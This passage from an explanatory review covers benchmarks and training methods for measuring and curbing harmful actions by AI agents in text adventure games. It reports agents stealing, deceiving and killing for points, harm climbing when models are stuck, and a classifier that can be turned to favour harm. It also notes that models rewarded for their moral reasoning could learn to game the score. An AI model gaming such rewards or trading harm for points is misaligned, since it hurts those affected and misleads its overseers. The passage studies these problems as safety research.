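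The moral prompt had much less effect. Violations fell by 6%, which could be noise with only ten playthroughs per story. Stealing fell from 91 to 80, but deception stayed at about 108. Llama 2 scored hardly better than random, so its modest harm scores don't show restraint. It may not have played well enough to benefit from harm. A stronger model would test the prompt better.

Mujtaba and colleagues then tried correcting agents after training. They trained a classifier for each kind of harm on labels from other stories, and mixed its preferences with those of the agent:

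$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

Here *π*(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*, and *α* is the classifier's share of the decision. With *α* at 0.5, total violations fell to about 100, but the agent won only 15.6% of the points, little more than half of what it had won before. The conscience reduced violations almost as much, with a far smaller loss of points.

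The new method is better than the conscience at targeting one kind of harm. Deception fell from 142 to 65 with the deception classifier in full control, but only to 98 with the conscience. Suppressing killing, however, tended to increase deception, probably because a lie is often the milder option in the stories. The method can also be used to favor harmful choices, which brought agents trained with a conscience close to their original levels of killing and deception.

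### Later models and moral rewards

Language models can now play the Infocom games without a separate learning agent. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 500 commands per game and instructed them only to finish it, so any restraint had to come from the models themselves. Without hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made almost the same progress (30.9% and 31.2%), but Grok 4's harm score was 30.4 and o3's was 18.7. Each model played each game only once in this setting, so the exact gap is uncertain. These scores are not comparable with those from 2021 because the episodes are much longer.

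Harm seems to build up when a model is stuck. When Phan and colleagues extended the limit to 800 commands, Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress rose only from 23.2% to 25.4%, while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8. Some of this harm may come from experimentation. The models could return to any earlier point in the game, as people do with saved games, and the score apparently still counts harm undone this way.

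Both benchmarks remain in use for safety testing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports a risk index for new models that includes MACHIAVELLI and the TextQuests harm score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result at the time, but the newsletter gives only its average over six tests, so we can't tell how it behaved in the games.

Other researchers have used moral judgments as rewards for training language models. Much of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which betraying the other player pays more in any single round but both do worse if both betray. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes a method by Tennant and colleagues that adds a moral judgment of each move to the game's payoff. The 2026 paper instead rewards the reasoning behind the move:

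$$R = R_{\text{env}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

*R*<sub>env</sub> is the payoff, and *R*<sub>reasoning</sub> is a score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, based partly on whether the reasoning is sound and supports the action. Nobody had checked these scores against people's moral judgments. A player trained this way could learn to write reasoning that scores well without becoming more considerate.

It's also unclear how far such training carries over to other situations. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that Tennant and colleagues tested their models on games very similar to those used in training. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), nine language models without this training played repeated games with moral stakes, and how morally they acted varied markedly with the type of game. A risk to the agent's own survival had a moderate effect.

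### Whose morals, and in what context?

All these harm scores depend on people's decisions about what counts as harm. Two of Jiminy Cricket's annotators independently labeled 42 scenes and gave the same detailed label 95% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed trained crowdworkers 210 labeled scenes, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the original label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label only 24% of the time. The annotators shared a rulebook, so their agreement shows that they applied it consistently but doesn't show that other people would accept it. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data lean heavily toward Western norms.

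The crowdworkers may have disagreed partly because they saw the context. Jiminy Cricket's labels exclude context by design, so an action is marked as bad if it has a bad aspect, even when something else might justify it. In *Zork I*, for example, breaking into a house earns points but counts as wrong, although most players would see it as the start of the adventure. The same rules would work badly in NetHack. Killing a kitten would count as 2, but so would killing a jackal that had attacked the hero. An agent with a strong penalty for both would spare its pet, but it would also avoid fighting attackers and soon die.

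Missing information causes a different kind of error. RoBERTa's only input is the proposed command, so it can't tell whether the box in "I open the box." belongs to the player or to someone else. Motif's reward model has a similar problem when a message doesn't mention who got hurt or why. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers take both the scene and the choice as input, and they were right about 89% of the time on average. But they too are limited to what the story's author wrote down, so they may miss a theft if the scene doesn't make clear that the item belongs to someone else.
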